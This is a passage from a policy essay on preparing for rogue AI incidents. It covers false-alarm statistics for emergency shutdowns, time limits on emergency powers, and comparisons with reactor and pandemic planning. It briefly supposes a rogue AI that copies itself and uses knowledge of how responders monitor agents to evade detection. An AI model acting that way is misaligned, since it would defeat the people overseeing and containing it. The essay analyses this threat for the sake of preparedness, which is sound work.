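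Writers do not need to stop discussing rogue AI for fear of creating it. Tice and colleagues got their best results without removing negative material, and many of their positive stories showed an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. Developers could add such stories late in training, though this would lower average performance on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. Developers do have good reason to keep the details of emergency plans out of training data, because a model that had read exactly how responders monitor agents or search for hidden copies might use the information to avoid detection.

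### False alarms and misused powers

A plan to shut down data centres, networks or power supplies gives somebody the authority to do it. That person might act on a false alarm, or use a real one as an excuse to silence opponents.

Someone who believes that rogue AI is inevitable might trust an alarm too readily. If one incident is certain to happen in the next ten years and is equally likely on any day, the chance that it happens today is only one in 3,650. Even if an alarm is 1,000 times more likely to sound on the day of the incident than on any other day, an alarm today has only about a 22% chance of being right. Being certain that an incident will happen within ten years should therefore make very little difference to an official deciding whether to cut off the power today.

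The best default depends on how much harm a mistake would do. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), OpenAI's responders must pause an agent's activity after an alert unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. That is sensible for one company's agents, because staff can restart them. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for shutting down a country's power, but he allows for exceptions. If an AI had already damaged people's ability to respond, an automatic breaker with an extreme threshold might be the only option. Operators might also need instructions to shut down if they could not reach anyone in charge. A severe storm could also cut communications, so those instructions would have to require some other sign of an attack too.

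Requiring two detectors to agree would reduce needless shutdowns. A detector that checks for danger every hour, with a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm each time, has a 23% chance of causing at least one needless shutdown in 30 years. If two independent detectors must agree, the chance falls to about one in four million. But if each detector recognises 90% of real attacks, the two will agree on only 81% of them. The number of detectors a government should require therefore depends on whether it has more to fear from a needless shutdown or a missed attack.

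Better equipment does less to prevent deliberate abuse. Nobody can currently confirm that responders have removed every copy of an AI, so a government could use that uncertainty to prolong an emergency indefinitely. Gruetzemacher recognises part of the danger, and says that a recovery would be inadequate if it restored infrastructure but concentrated power.

The law could make emergency powers expire after a week unless the legislature renewed them, and require the government to show its evidence to an independent court. It could also separate the power to shut down computing from the power to restrict communications, which is far more useful for suppressing dissent. With an expiry date, politicians might lift containment too early, but frequent votes would at least make them take responsibility for that choice.

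A frightened government would probably demand emergency powers whether or not anyone had planned for them, so refusing to plan would not prevent abuse. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of Curi's report for Axios, says that AI executives see no chance of new regulation now but want to shape the laws that follow a first catastrophe. One Democratic aide pointed to cooperation in Washington during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. Laws can pass quickly in a crisis, and companies with proposals ready will have an advantage. Drafting limits on emergency powers beforehand would give courts, legislators and critics time to object.

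Planning could also reduce the need for drastic powers. Ravetz, Zumbrunn and Ramirez, in *Is AI becoming feral?*, compare AI to a tame animal that has slipped out of control. They warn that trying to control such a system can make it more dangerous, but they do not think catastrophe is inevitable and believe early recognition may stop it. If a plan lets responders isolate a few machines on the first day, they might not have to shut down a whole region in the second week.

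### How governments plan for other disasters

Governments combine prevention and preparation for many other dangers. Nuclear power stations have systems that shut down the reactor automatically, thick containment buildings in case those systems fail, and evacuation plans in case radiation escapes. Engineers can want all three without believing that a meltdown is inevitable, and having an evacuation plan does not remove the need for the shutdown systems.

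Pandemics are a closer match for Ball's argument, because few experts doubt there will be another. Governments still pay for laboratory safety and disease surveillance as well as vaccines and hospital capacity. They cannot prevent every outbreak, but they can make outbreaks rarer and stop some from becoming pandemics. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, concludes that it is unclear whether pandemics or nuclear war could plausibly cause human extinction, but that their likelihood and scale strongly justify both prevention and mitigation.

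Neither comparison is exact, because a rogue AI could copy itself, unlike a reactor, and read the response plan, unlike a virus. Planners would therefore have to keep more of their methods secret and test them against an opponent that adapts. Governments have also funded both kinds of work for pandemics and still done too little of each.

Some preparations are useful against several disasters, so their value depends even less on whether rogue AI is inevitable. *No Place to Hide?* (2026) reviewed research on which places could best withstand seven kinds of catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear war, volcanic eruptions and large cyberattacks. Good government, decentralised systems and self-sufficiency in food helped against many of them. No place was resilient to everything, and some advantages conflicted. Even Australia, which did best across the widest range of disasters, would need international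 trade and cooperation.

If a food reserve costs $15 billion and would reduce the damage from a $1 trillion disaster by 20%, a 5% chance of rogue AI would not justify buying it, because the expected benefit would be $10 billion. A separate 10% chance of an equally costly pandemic or volcanic eruption would add about $20 billion if the reserve helped just as much, bringing the total benefit to about $30 billion. A government could then justify the reserve even if it thought the chance of rogue AI was zero.
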